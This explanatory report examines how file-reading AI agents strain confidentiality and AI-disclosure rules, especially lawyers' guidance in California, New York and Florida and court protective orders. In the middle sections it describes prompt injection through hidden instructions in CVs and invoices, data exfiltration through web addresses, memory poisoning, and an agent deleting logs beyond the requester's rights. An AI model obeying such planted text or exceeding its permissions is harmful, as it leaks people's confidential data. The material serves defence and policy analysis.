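# AI agents with access to files: why disclosure and confidentiality rules written for chatbots do not fit

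## How an agent that reads files differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes text from a person and returns text from a language model. An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model chooses a tool, such as one for reading files, running commands or requesting web pages, and a program runs it. This repeats until the task is complete. Programmers were early users of agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork applies the same design to office work. These products usually have filesystem access, which means they can list, open, change or delete files on a computer or shared drive.

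Many professions and institutions wrote their AI rules when using AI meant typing or pasting into a chatbot. These rules govern what a person may type, paste or upload, or when they must declare that they used the tool. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the chatbots of that period as stateless and single-pass, meaning that each question gets an answer and no memory or loop connects one exchange to the next. Agents, by contrast, work in lasting workspaces with files, logs and permissions. A rule about pasting fits a chatbot well because what the person pastes is nearly all the model receives, but a person can give an agent a folder without pasting anything.

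### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an engineer's account of how OpenAI's product works. Stripped of detail, it runs like this:

1. A person types an instruction. The agent program, which runs on that person's computer, adds the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the current folder. All of this together forms the prompt.
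2. The program sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "print the contents of README.md".
3. If the model returned a tool call, the program carries it out on the computer.
4. The program appends the result, in this case the full text of README.md, to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The model returns another tool call or a final answer, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until it returns an answer.

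The model reads files indirectly. It produces text that names a file, and an ordinary program opens the file. The contents then enter the context window, the text the model can use at one time, alongside the person's instruction.

Users have to specify little when they give an agent a task. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The agent runs the tests, reads auth.ts and a second file that the user did not mention, edits the code, runs the tests again and reports success. Anthropic presents this as a convenience, and its *How Claude Code works* advises users to delegate as they would to a capable colleague and leave the choice of files to the agent. A long task can involve hundreds of steps. When the context window fills up, the program replaces older material with a summary, and instructions from early in the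 conversation can be lost.

### What leaves the computer

The phrase "runs locally" is misleading for these agents. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, but Anthropic's *Data usage* says it sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, since the model runs on a server. The prompt includes the text of any file the agent has opened. If the agent lists a file without opening it, the prompt includes the file's name. If the agent searches for a word, the prompt includes the matching lines from any file that contains it. Cowork's sessions themselves run in the cloud, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that the company's servers process any local files the agent opens.

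Codex also resends the whole conversation with each request. Bolin explains that this keeps every request self-contained, which helps OpenAI serve customers who want it to store nothing. A file that the agent opens early in a session is therefore sent again at every later step, though to the same recipient, until the program summarises the history. A firm can avoid sending file text to an outside company by running a model on its own hardware, and Codex lets users choose which server receives the requests.

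How long the provider keeps the text depends on the account, the model and sometimes the employer. Anthropic gives 30 days as the standard period for business customers. For individual subscribers, the period is 30 days, or five years if they let the company use their data to improve its models. Some organisations arrange for zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store prompts and responses after it has replied. Even then, since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, and its *Zero data retention* lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models that require retention by default. The company may also keep a session for up to two years if its systems flag a policy violation. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for the compliance record of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on staff computers.

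### Inherited permissions

An agent program normally runs under the user's own account, so the operating system lets it do whatever that account may do. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Many Cowork add-ons also run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program there.

An office network lets a lawyer open a client's file because she needs it for her work and owes the client a duty of confidentiality. An AI agent running under her name gets the same access without having that duty. The network's access controls limit what each employee can open, but they don't distinguish an employee from her agent.

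Some products limit what the agent can access. Cowork reaches only the folders the user has connected. Codex uses a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, write or contact, but Bolin notes that it covers only the command tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting services to agents, have to provide their own limits.

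The security principle of least privilege, which long predates AI agents, is to give a person or program only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a company gives a software-update agent write access to the whole filesystem. An employee outside the IT department asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee's do not. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the more permissions a user grants an agent, the more damage its failure can do.

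### Two duties and five assumptions

This report distinguishes confidentiality duties from AI-use disclosure, partly because the word "disclosure" is used in both kinds of rule. A *confidentiality duty* is an obligation, from law, contract or professional rules, not to reveal certain information. *AI-use disclosure* is a statement to a journal, court or client that a person used AI, and how. Meeting one requirement doesn't meet the other. A researcher can fully declare her use of an agent and still have breached confidentiality because the agent sent a confidential manuscript to a provider. She can also run a model on her own machine, reveal nothing to anyone, and still break a journal's rule by not mentioning the model. To comply with either kind of rule, she has to know what the tool read and did.

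People who wrote rules for prompting could take five things for granted, and an agent can break each of them.

1. **A person picks each item shared.** Given a folder and a task, an agent picks the files itself.
2. **One known provider receives it.** While it works, an agent can also pass text to websites, search services and third-party add-ons.
3. **The text cannot instruct the tool.** A model may follow a sentence inside a file as though its user had typed it.
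4. **A person reads the output before anything happens.** An agent can change files, run commands or send messages before anyone looks.
5. **Exposure ends with the session.** An agent can leave transcripts and memory notes behind, and later sessions can load them.

Some of these assumptions were already doubtful for chatbots. Chatbot providers also kept conversations, and a pasted document could always contain a misleading sentence. But a model without tools can only respond with text, so a bad answer has consequences only if a person acts on it.

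Vendors offer approval prompts to put that person back, but the prompts help less with confidentiality than one might expect. In the permission system that Anthropic describes for Claude Code, running a command or editing a file requires approval, but reading a file does not. This makes sense for preventing damage, since reading a file doesn't harm it, but for a confidentiality duty the read is the act that matters. Current versions of Claude Code also start interactive sessions in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews most actions in the user's place.

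Human approval is a weak safeguard even where it applies. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison discussed a test published by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid developers worked with an agent and, partway through, were asked to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions. The company was arguing for auto mode when it released these figures, but the low refusal rate is plausible among people who have already approved dozens of requests that day.

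### A folder of 200 files

Suppose a professional keeps 200 files in one folder, and three of them fall under a confidentiality duty. She can get a chatbot's help with one invoice by uploading just that file. When she asks an agent to sort the invoices, she connects the whole folder. The agent lists the folder but can't identify files from names like "scan_0412.pdf", so it opens 60 files to see what they are, including the three confidential ones.

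| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files whose contents went to the provider | 1 | 60 |
| Confidential files among them | 0 | 3 |
| File names that went to the provider | 1 | 200 |
| Files she picked individually | 1 | 0 |
| What she knows afterwards | Exactly which file she sent | That the agent has sorted the invoices |

No attacker was involved, and the agent did its job, which required reading each file to find out whether it was an invoice. An instruction to skip anything confidential would not have protected the three confidential files, because the model can recognise a confidential text only after receiving it. If the agent opens the files one at a time, resends its history as Codex does, and can fit them all in the context window, it sends the first file 60 times. The total is 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 transmissions of file contents, though the repeats give the provider no new information.

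Connecting a folder is a different act from the one a rule on uploading describes. She made 200 files available, the agent sent 60 of them, and she had only one kind of document in mind. One could argue that she chose to share all 200 by connecting the folder, and it is safer for her to think of it that way. Whether sending the three files breaches her duty depends on her contract with the provider and on her profession's rules.

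According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file in a hidden folder on the user's computer. If she knows where to look, with some patience she could reconstruct the list of 60. By default the program deletes these transcripts after 30 days. Until then, they also hold a new copy of the three confidential texts outside the folder where she keeps them. The transcripts Anthropic stores are harder to inspect. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Claude Code users had no web page showing which of their transcripts Anthropic was storing.

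### Prompt injection and data poisoning

So far nobody in the example has meant any harm. An attacker can exploit the same arrangement by writing something the agent will read.

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. Specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system later processes.

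David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to correct the comparison many security professionals make with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with queries that force the database to treat whatever is entered as data. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and the candidate's CV. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to give priority to real instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C thinks these measures may never remove the risk entirely.

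Results from 2026 are better than that might suggest, but mixed. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test its models in auto mode against 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any classifier could catch an instruction to install a malicious software package that looks innocent. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger ran three variants of an attack five times each, and they succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time. Fifteen runs are few, and Rehberger does not call them comprehensive, but they are enough to show that the zero out of 720 result does not extend to every attack a motivated person might devise.

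Data poisoning means planting material in training data, a knowledge base, stored memory or configuration files so that a system later misbehaves. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the term only for training data. The wider sense is more useful for agents because they reuse files that are much easier for an attacker to reach than a model's training data. Claude Code, for instance, loads a project instruction file and the beginning of its own memory file at the start of each session.

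Prompt injection and data poisoning differ mainly in when they take effect. An injected instruction works in the session in which the model reads it. Poisoned material stays in something the system will use again, so it can affect a session in which nobody opened the attacker's document. In the folder of 200 files, an invoice with a hidden line telling the agent to copy out other files would be prompt injection. A false note in the agent's memory that this supplier's invoices never need checking would be data poisoning. An attacker can combine the two by using the hidden line to make the agent write the false note.

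### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can use a hidden instruction to steal data only if the agent has access to something worth taking and a way to send it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is named for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The unauthorised transfer of data to an outside party is called exfiltration. An agent sorting the 200 files has access to private data, and if one invoice came from a stranger, it is also exposed to untrusted content. If it can request web pages, it can send data out, because a web address can contain stolen text. A hidden instruction in the stranger's invoice could then lead the agent to read the other files and request an address on the attacker's server with their contents attached.

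Remove any one of the three and this chain breaks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule: until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three similar properties in a session, and one that needs all three should work under supervision. Meta's third property is slightly broader than Willison's, since it includes changing things as well as sending them. Applied to the folder, the rule leaves the professional with these options:

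- She can keep out untrusted content, by letting the agent read only documents from people she trusts. The hidden instruction then never reaches the model.
- She can keep out private data, by moving the three confidential files elsewhere first. The agent may still obey the instruction but finds little to steal. This requires her to know where the three files are, and a person who wants an agent to sort her folder may not.
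- She can close the way out, by switching off web access and requiring her approval for any message. The agent may read the instruction and the files, but cannot deliver them to the attacker.

Willison argues that an agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest capability to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, does this for ChatGPT by limiting outbound requests. Injected text can still reach the model and cause it to give a wrong answer.

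Blocking every route by which data can leave is harder than it sounds. Anthropic had restricted the web tool in its Claude chatbot so that the model could not put a user's data into a web address and then visit it, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and induced the model to spell out a user's name by following the links in turn. Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic closed the gap. In a demonstration against Claude Cowork, a document made the agent send out a user's files, also through an address that the product allowed.

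Even a perfect block would close only one route by which confidential information can leak. Meta lists agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that its rule does not address. An agent can also put a sentence from a confidential file into a summary that its user then forwards in good faith. The connection to the model's provider also has to stay open, or the agent stops working. When asked to sort the invoices, the agent therefore still sends the three confidential files to the provider, even if every other outbound connection is closed and no attacker is involved.

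## Lawyers' confidentiality rules: California's 2023 and 2026 guidance

Whether sending those three files to the provider breaches a duty depends on the profession. Lawyers owe one of the strictest duties of confidentiality, and California is a useful example because its State Bar, which regulates lawyers there, has written its AI guidance twice. It published the first version in November 2023, when lawyers mostly used chatbots, and replaced it in May 2026 with one that covers agents. The board paper for the change includes a redline, a copy of the old text with the edits marked, so readers can see which rules the drafters dropped.

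### Guidance written for prompting

*Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) reproduces the 2023 wording. Lawyers could not enter confidential client information into an AI tool that lacked adequate confidentiality and security protections. They had to anonymise the information and leave out details that could identify the client. They were also supposed to consult IT or security specialists, read the terms of use, and make sure the provider would not share what they entered or use it for its own purposes, such as training.

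A lawyer takes all of these steps before she sends the prompt. She chooses a passage, removes the names and pastes the rest into a tool whose provider she has checked. The guidance therefore makes the first two of the five assumptions, that a person picks each item and that one known provider receives it.

Other bar associations gave similar guidance in 2024. In January, The Florida Bar issued Opinion 24-1, which advises lawyers to research a tool's policies on keeping data, sharing it and learning from it. RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the opinion is advisory only. The opinion recommends getting a client's informed consent before giving confidential information to an outside AI program.

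The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules nearly every state has adopted in some form, went into more detail about consent in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a "self-learning" tool, meaning one that may use what lawyers enter to produce later answers for other people. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what kinds of information it will receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client benefits. The ABA applied this even to a tool that only one firm uses, because information from one client's case could appear in an answer to a colleague working on another.

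Lawyers will find consent of this kind hard to obtain for an agent. A client can make an informed decision about uploading a lease to a named tool, but if the lawyer connects a folder, she can honestly tell the client only that the agent may read anything in it. The folder may also contain a file from a second client, whose consent she never sought because she didn't plan to use AI on that client's work.

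The self-learning test also covers only whether a provider trains on customers' data, not how many files an agent opens. Providers commonly promise business customers that they won't train on their data, so an agent can pass the test and still open 60 files to find a handful of invoices.

### The court's letter and the new text

In a letter dated 22 August 2025, the Supreme Court of California directed the State Bar to consider moving the 2023 principles into the comments on the Rules of Professional Conduct, the explanatory notes printed under each rule. It also asked the State Bar to consider guidance on newer developments, including "agentic AI" tools. The court described these as automated programs that plan and carry out tasks step by step toward a goal, with little or no human intervention.

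The State Bar's ethics committee, COPRAC, reconvened its AI working group and brought in outside experts. Mohebbi and Brewer report that the group watched live demonstrations of agents and considered whether the guidance, the rules or both needed to change. It produced new guidance and separate proposed rule comments. The State Bar's trustees approved the guidance in May 2026.

COPRAC describes a new section on agents as the most substantive addition. It also made deletions, and in some respects the 2026 text is looser than the one it replaced:

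- The duty to anonymise client information is gone.
- So is the instruction to make sure that the provider neither shares the information nor uses it for itself.
- Security protocols that had to be "stringent" now have to be "reasonable".
- Where lawyers once could not use a tool without adequate protections, they now must not, "as a general matter", enter confidential information into one that may present material risks, unless the client has given informed consent.

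The duty to anonymise could hardly have survived, because an agent opens the original files with the names still in them. A lawyer under that duty would have to redact a copy of the whole folder before the agent could start. That may be worth doing for a very sensitive case, but it removes most of the reason for using an agent. Still, anyone could apply the old test by checking whether the client's name was in the prompt. The 2026 text has no equally simple test for what a tool may read.

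In 2023, COPRAC advised that a lawyer "should" consider telling the client that she intended to use AI. Its 2026 guidance changed "should" to "must", though the lawyer still decides whether to tell the client. She must also now follow a client's instructions that restrict AI, whereas COPRAC previously asked her only to review them.

The 2023 guidance required lawyers to review both the input and the output of an AI tool, but the 2026 passage on competence mentions only outputs. This small deletion matters for agents because their input includes every file they have opened, the part of the work the user is least likely to see. Lawyers using a chatbot could review the input by rereading what they had typed.

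### Isolated tools, integrated tools and agents

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes three ways of using AI: as an isolated tool that works from prompts, as a tool integrated with other applications and data, or as an agent that has continuing access to data and can act on its own. A lawyer's diligence and supervision must match the system's access and autonomy.

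The State Bar does not define isolated or integrated tools, but the folder of 200 files gives an idea of each. If the lawyer uploads one invoice to a chatbot, she is using an isolated tool. If she asks a question and a search assistant inside the firm's document system retrieves passages, she is using an integrated tool. If she asks a program to sort the invoices and it opens files until it has finished, she is using an agent.

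The 2026 guidance improves on the 2023 guidance because COPRAC no longer assumes that the lawyer supplies everything the tool receives. It notes that agents, unlike isolated tools, may have persistent or automated access to large volumes of client information in email, document systems and client files.

The scale combines two properties, access and autonomy, that can vary independently. A program that can read the firm's whole drive but cannot change or send anything has a lot of access and little autonomy. One that works unattended overnight in a single folder has the reverse. Access matters more than autonomy for confidentiality, though autonomy matters more for preventing damage. A lawyer who treats the scale mainly as a measure of autonomy might supervise the first program lightly, although it can expose far more client information to the provider.

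The guidance's definition of an agent is also imprecise. It describes agentic systems as performing tasks "without human prompting", but the lawyer who asked for sorted invoices did prompt the agent once. The court's description fits better. This mismatch is weak grounds for arguing that products like Cowork fall outside the guidance, because the next sentence covers systems that select tools and carry out tasks without immediate human intervention.

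### The duties applied to the folder

The example changes slightly for a law office, because a lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything in a client's file, including invoices. Suppose that 197 of the 200 files concern client A. The other three, which a colleague misfiled, concern client B, who has told the firm not to use AI. When the lawyer asks an agent to sort A's invoices, it opens 60 files, including B's three.

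Under the 2026 guidance she must "carefully evaluate and limit the scope of such access". Connecting the firm's whole drive would probably have broken this duty. She connected only one folder, but it is unclear whether that limit is tight enough. COPRAC does not specify whether access should be limited by drive, client, matter, folder or single file. It also does not limit access to what the task requires, as the principle of least privilege would. If it did, she would have had to find the invoices and move them to their own folder first, which is most of the job she wanted the agent to do. It is also unclear whether telling the agent to skip certain files counts as limiting access, since the agent could still open them unless a technical block prevented it.

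COPRAC warns that a poorly configured agent may disclose confidential information, "including across different matters". An agent plainly does so if its summary for client A quotes a price from one of client B's contracts. It is less clear whether disclosure occurs when B's text enters the context window but never appears in the output. Lawyers in the same firm can often see one another's files, so one could argue that no information has passed from one client to the other.

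Client B's instruction raises a similar problem. B's files reached an AI provider against B's wishes, and B would hardly accept that the instruction covered only work done for B. But a lawyer's duty to follow a client's limits on AI applies "in connection with the representation of the client", and the lawyer was working for A at the time. A literal reader could conclude that she never used AI for B.

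An agent's memory notes carry over between sessions, which also makes it harder to keep matters separate. The guidance covers persistent access to files but does not mention agent memory or saved transcripts. A firm that keeps each matter's files in a separate folder still has to decide for itself whether an agent may use the same memory file for more than one matter.

The lawyer must also put "appropriate monitoring" in place. If that means monitoring only actions, a log of changed files and sent messages is enough, but it won't include the 60 file reads. If it includes reading, she needs a list of the files the agent opened. She could reconstruct one from the agent's transcripts, but Claude Code deletes those after 30 days by default, and client B might not ask until the third month. The guidance sets no period for keeping such records. A log of file reads comes too late to protect B, because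 the provider has the text before the entry appears, but the lawyer can use it to identify which client to notify.

The strictest duty is that a lawyer must not deploy an agent in a way that permits "autonomous external transmission of client information" without appropriate safeguards and human review. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every agent that runs on a provider's servers. The agent that chose 60 files, for example, sent their contents to an outside company before anyone had reviewed them.

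COPRAC probably did not intend that. Its examples of transmission are automated communications, filings and data transfers, and it lists coordinating document review as a normal use of agents. "External" more plausibly means anyone other than the provider the lawyer has vetted. The duty then hardly applies to the 60 readings, and she has to judge them under the vaguer duties on access and monitoring.

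On that narrower reading, the duty still helps against attackers, because an arrangement that "permits" autonomous transmission can breach it before anything leaks. If the agent can open any web address and one of the invoices came from a stranger, the arrangement permits such transmission even if no attack happens. The guidance does not mention prompt injection, but a lawyer who took this duty seriously would close the same outbound routes that Willison recommends closing.

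"Human review" could mean that a person checks each transmission or approves the arrangement once. Even checking each transmission may not help much, because few developers refused the dangerous command in the test that Anthropic published.

### The proposed rule comments

The guidance explains existing duties. COPRAC also wants to add comments on AI to six of the rules themselves. It first proposed these comments in March 2026, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and revised three in the June version of the *Proposed Amendments* (2026).

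| Rule | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Competence | Review and verify any output, using professional judgment | Use professional judgment on every aspect of AI use, including inputs and outputs; verify cited authorities |
| 1.4 Communication | Tell the client enough for informed decisions when AI poses a significant risk or materially affects the work | Keep evaluating what to tell the client, considering benefits as well as risks |
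| 1.6 Confidentiality | "Reveal" includes exposing information to AI tools where this creates a *material* risk of improper use | The risk must be *substantial*; lawyers consider a list of factors |
| 3.3 Candour to courts | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | No change |
| 5.1 Managers | Make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI | No change |
| 5.3 Nonlawyer staff | Instruct and supervise staff on technology, including AI | No change |

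None of the AI proposals is in force. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists a further comment period on them, open until 12 January 2027, and the state Supreme Court would have to adopt any change. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) notes that these would be the first obligations specific to AI in California's rules. They would be weak obligations, because under those rules a comment helps interpret a rule but cannot by itself be the basis for discipline.

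The June version of the comment on rule 1.1 restores the word "inputs", which had dropped out of the guidance a month earlier. This makes the comment better suited to agents, because it gives a lawyer a reason to ask what the tool read as well as what it wrote.

The comment on rule 1.6 applies most directly to a lawyer who connects a folder to an agent. She would "reveal" information by exposing it to an AI tool if the exposure creates a substantial risk that someone will use the information in a way inconsistent with her duty. "Exposing" suits agents better than "inputting" because connecting a folder exposes its contents whether the lawyer or the agent picks the files. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reported that the change from "material" to "substantial" raised the threshold for a violation.

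To judge the risk, the lawyer would consider whether the provider keeps the data or trains on it, what security it has, and whether unauthorised users or third parties could get access. These questions are sensible, but they all concern the system and who can access its data. The lawyer passes the test if the provider is secure and does not train on client data, whether she exposes one file or 200, but she may fail by exposing a single file to a careless provider. She would never have to ask whether the agent needed the file for its task. Under this comment, client B's three files would count as revealed only if the system were risky enough, and B's instruction would need some other basis to bind the lawyer.

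### New York and Florida

The House of Delegates of the New York State Bar Association, a voluntary membership body, approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October 2026, five months after California's 2026 guidance. The 96-page document has a separate guideline for agents, 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". Guidelines 6A (data governance) and 6B (preserving confidentiality when using AI tools) deal with confidentiality.

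California's COPRAC discusses an agent's access to client files under the duty of confidentiality, while New York places its agent guideline, 9E, among the duties of supervision. It comes directly after 9D, which covers nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. The association's commentary devotes about twelve pages to supervision and about three to confidentiality. Page counts are a crude measure, but the emphasis on supervision fits the title of 9E, which defines its subject by a system's authority to act. That title makes it easy to overlook an agent that only reads files, so a New York lawyer with a folder of client files should start from 6A and 6B as well as 9E.

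Florida's new opinion is still a draft. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that the Florida Bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on it in the week of 10 December 2026. If the committee approves it, the board of governors would probably hold a final vote in spring 2027.

The Florida draft includes an example similar to the folder one. A lawyer gives an agent broad access and asks it to manage her calendar. To do so, it might have other agents read her email, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and draft agendas. As with the invoices, a narrow request can lead to a lot of reading. The draft warns that each of these tasks carries its own risks, and that a lawyer who doesn't understand them can quickly break the rules.

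Under the draft's strictest limits, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or perform work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Lawyers should tell clients when an AI program is communicating with them and when an agent is recording a conversation. They should also warn clients that files and chats clients create themselves with an outside AI provider may not be privileged, a question courts have begun to decide.

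California's guidance follows the same pattern. It flatly prohibits lawyers from letting AI systems file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf. Lawyers can apply that rule without interpreting anything, but the duties about what an agent reads depend on words they have to interpret, such as "appropriate", "carefully" and "reasonable".

### Whether the existing duties are enough

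COPRAC considers the existing duties sufficient for now. Mohebbi and Brewer told the trustees that further rule changes may become necessary if AI raises problems the current rules do not adequately address. Until then, they said, guidance and new comments will help lawyers apply their existing duties.

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality has never depended on how a secret gets out. It applies to a lawyer who leaves a file on a train and to one who lends a contractor the key to the archive. Cathy Gellis, who teaches on law and AI at UC Law San Francisco, argues in Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) that nothing about AI removes the need for the ethical rules or limits their reach. Gellis adds that lawyers cannot yet presume that an AI tool complies with the rules, because such tools tend to collect, keep and reuse whatever they can access.

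Oregon's bar took much the same approach in a February 2026 formal opinion on AI agents that interview prospective clients. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the bar's answer on whether lawyers may use them was "Yes, qualified", and some of the qualifications apply to AI tools in general.

California's experience also supports the argument. The duty to anonymise was among the most specific rules in the 2023 guidance, and it lasted 30 months. A general duty to protect client information would not have needed revision when agents came into use.

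The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Before You Prompt* explains that Florida's 2024 opinion treats an AI tool much like a nonlawyer assistant, so the lawyer stays responsible for the result. It adds that lawyers are not competent to trust a tool with a client's confidences until they know how it handles what they enter. The comparison to an assistant is helpful for checking drafts but less so for reading files. If a new paralegal opens the wrong client's file, the information stays in the firm, but when an agent opens it, the text has already gone to the provider.

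Critics of this position can reply that "reasonable efforts", the standard COPRAC applies to AI, sets no usable limit on what an agent may read. Suppose one lawyer connects the whole folder of 200 files after reading the provider's terms, and another spends an hour moving the invoices into a separate folder first. Both can say they made reasonable efforts, and neither can tell from the guidance who is wrong. COPRAC's principle that more autonomy calls for more oversight does not specify how much more. "Reasonable efforts" is also milder than the wording of the California statute that creates the duty, which requires a lawyer to "maintain inviolate" a client's confidences.

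Colorado's Supreme Court heard this complaint in September 2024, while considering its own AI amendments. A Denver correspondent called the changes unobjectionable in a public comment because they contained "no enforceable imperatives" (Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025). Some supporters of COPRAC's approach also want more precision. *Supplemental Public Comment* (Morris, 2026) supports applying existing duties to AI but recommends clarifying the proposed standards on confidentiality and communication. Morris's law firm, GRSM, says the comment also addresses agents and proportionate review.

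A defender of general standards would answer that all such standards start out vague, and that disciplinary cases and ethics opinions make them specific. This is happening with invented citations. In April 2026 the State Bar of California publicised three disciplinary matters over AI misuse and fabricated authorities. Since June, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida has had to vouch for the legal authorities it cites.

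Unnecessary file reading by an AI agent is much less likely to be discovered than an invented case. An invented case appears in a court filing, where the judge and the other side can look it up. When an agent opens three files it didn't need, the sorted invoices may not show it. Client B never finds out and never complains, so no disciplinary body decides whether the lawyer's efforts were reasonable.

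COPRAC could set the missing confidentiality limit without creating a new duty. It has already used the old duty of candour to derive a rule that no agent may file a court document by itself. It could similarly use the duty of confidentiality to decide, for example, whether an agent working for one client may open another client's files.

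## Court orders on putting confidential documents into AI tools

When an agent opens the wrong client's file, that client may never find out. But in a lawsuit, the confidential files often come from the other side, whose lawyers can question the user under oath about how she handled them. Courts have therefore had to rule on putting confidential documents into AI tools, and a December 2026 ruling concerns an agent with access to a folder.

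### What a protective order does

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side gives the other relevant documents, in a process called discovery. Some contain trade secrets or personnel records. A protective order is a court order that limits who may see such documents and how they may use them. The parties often write it themselves. *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders for the District of Kansas*, from the federal district court there, tells them to agree on a draft and send it to the judge.

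A protective order differs from a lawyer's professional duty of confidentiality in several ways. It binds the people in the case, including litigants who have no lawyer and answer to no professional body. It usually covers only documents that one side has marked "CONFIDENTIAL", whereas a lawyer's duty covers nearly everything about her client. It protects the opponent's information, so a lawyer's own client cannot consent to its disclosure. The judge can punish a breach directly, for example by ordering the offender to pay the other side's costs.

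Some orders cover more than documents marked confidential. According to Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* (2026), the Kansas federal court in Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals restricted the use of publicly accessible AI tools with both confidential information and other discovery material.

### Morgan v. V2X

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026), Archie Morgan represented himself in a discrimination and retaliation suit against his former employer, V2X. He complained that V2X was withholding an insurance policy until he named his AI tool and accepted limits on using it. V2X handed over the policy but asked the court to order him to name the tool and to limit his use of it.

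On 30 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell gave Morgan ten days to name every platform he had used to "upload, submit, process, review, analyze, organize, or store" marked documents. Morgan had argued that naming his software would reveal his strategy. The judge agreed that the law protects a self-represented person's preparation for trial, but found that he hadn't shown how a product's name would reveal any of it. He appeared to have put confidential material into an AI system already, and V2X was entitled to know which one.

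Here, disclosing AI use served to protect confidentiality, because V2X needed the tool's name to judge whether anyone had compromised its documents. A name is less informative when the tool is an agent, since "Codex" identifies the provider but not which files the agent opened.

The judge rejected both sides' drafts of an AI clause and wrote a new one. Nobody covered by the order may "input, upload, or submit" confidential information to an AI platform unless the provider's contract meets these conditions:

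1. The provider may not store or use inputs to train or improve its model.
2. The provider may not disclose inputs to third parties, except where this is essential to delivering the service. Those third parties must accept obligations at least as protective as the order's.
3. The user can have all the confidential information removed or deleted on request.

The user must also keep written records of these protections. The judge acknowledged that the clause would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. The judge also cautioned both parties against marking too many documents confidential. Morgan could still use AI for anything that didn't involve uploading confidential documents.

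The order's second footnote may matter to people whose protective orders don't mention AI. The existing protective order in the case banned disclosure "generally and in any fashion", with listed exceptions. The judge thought that sending documents to an AI provider that stores them might already violate it.

In Litton v. Roblox, a California magistrate judge refused to add AI terms to the court's model protective order because the judge's standing order already had some, as eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026) explains.

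### Whether AI chats stay private

A protective order controls what a litigant may put into an AI tool. Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection determine whether the other side can demand to see her exchanges with the tool. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and work-product protection covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit.

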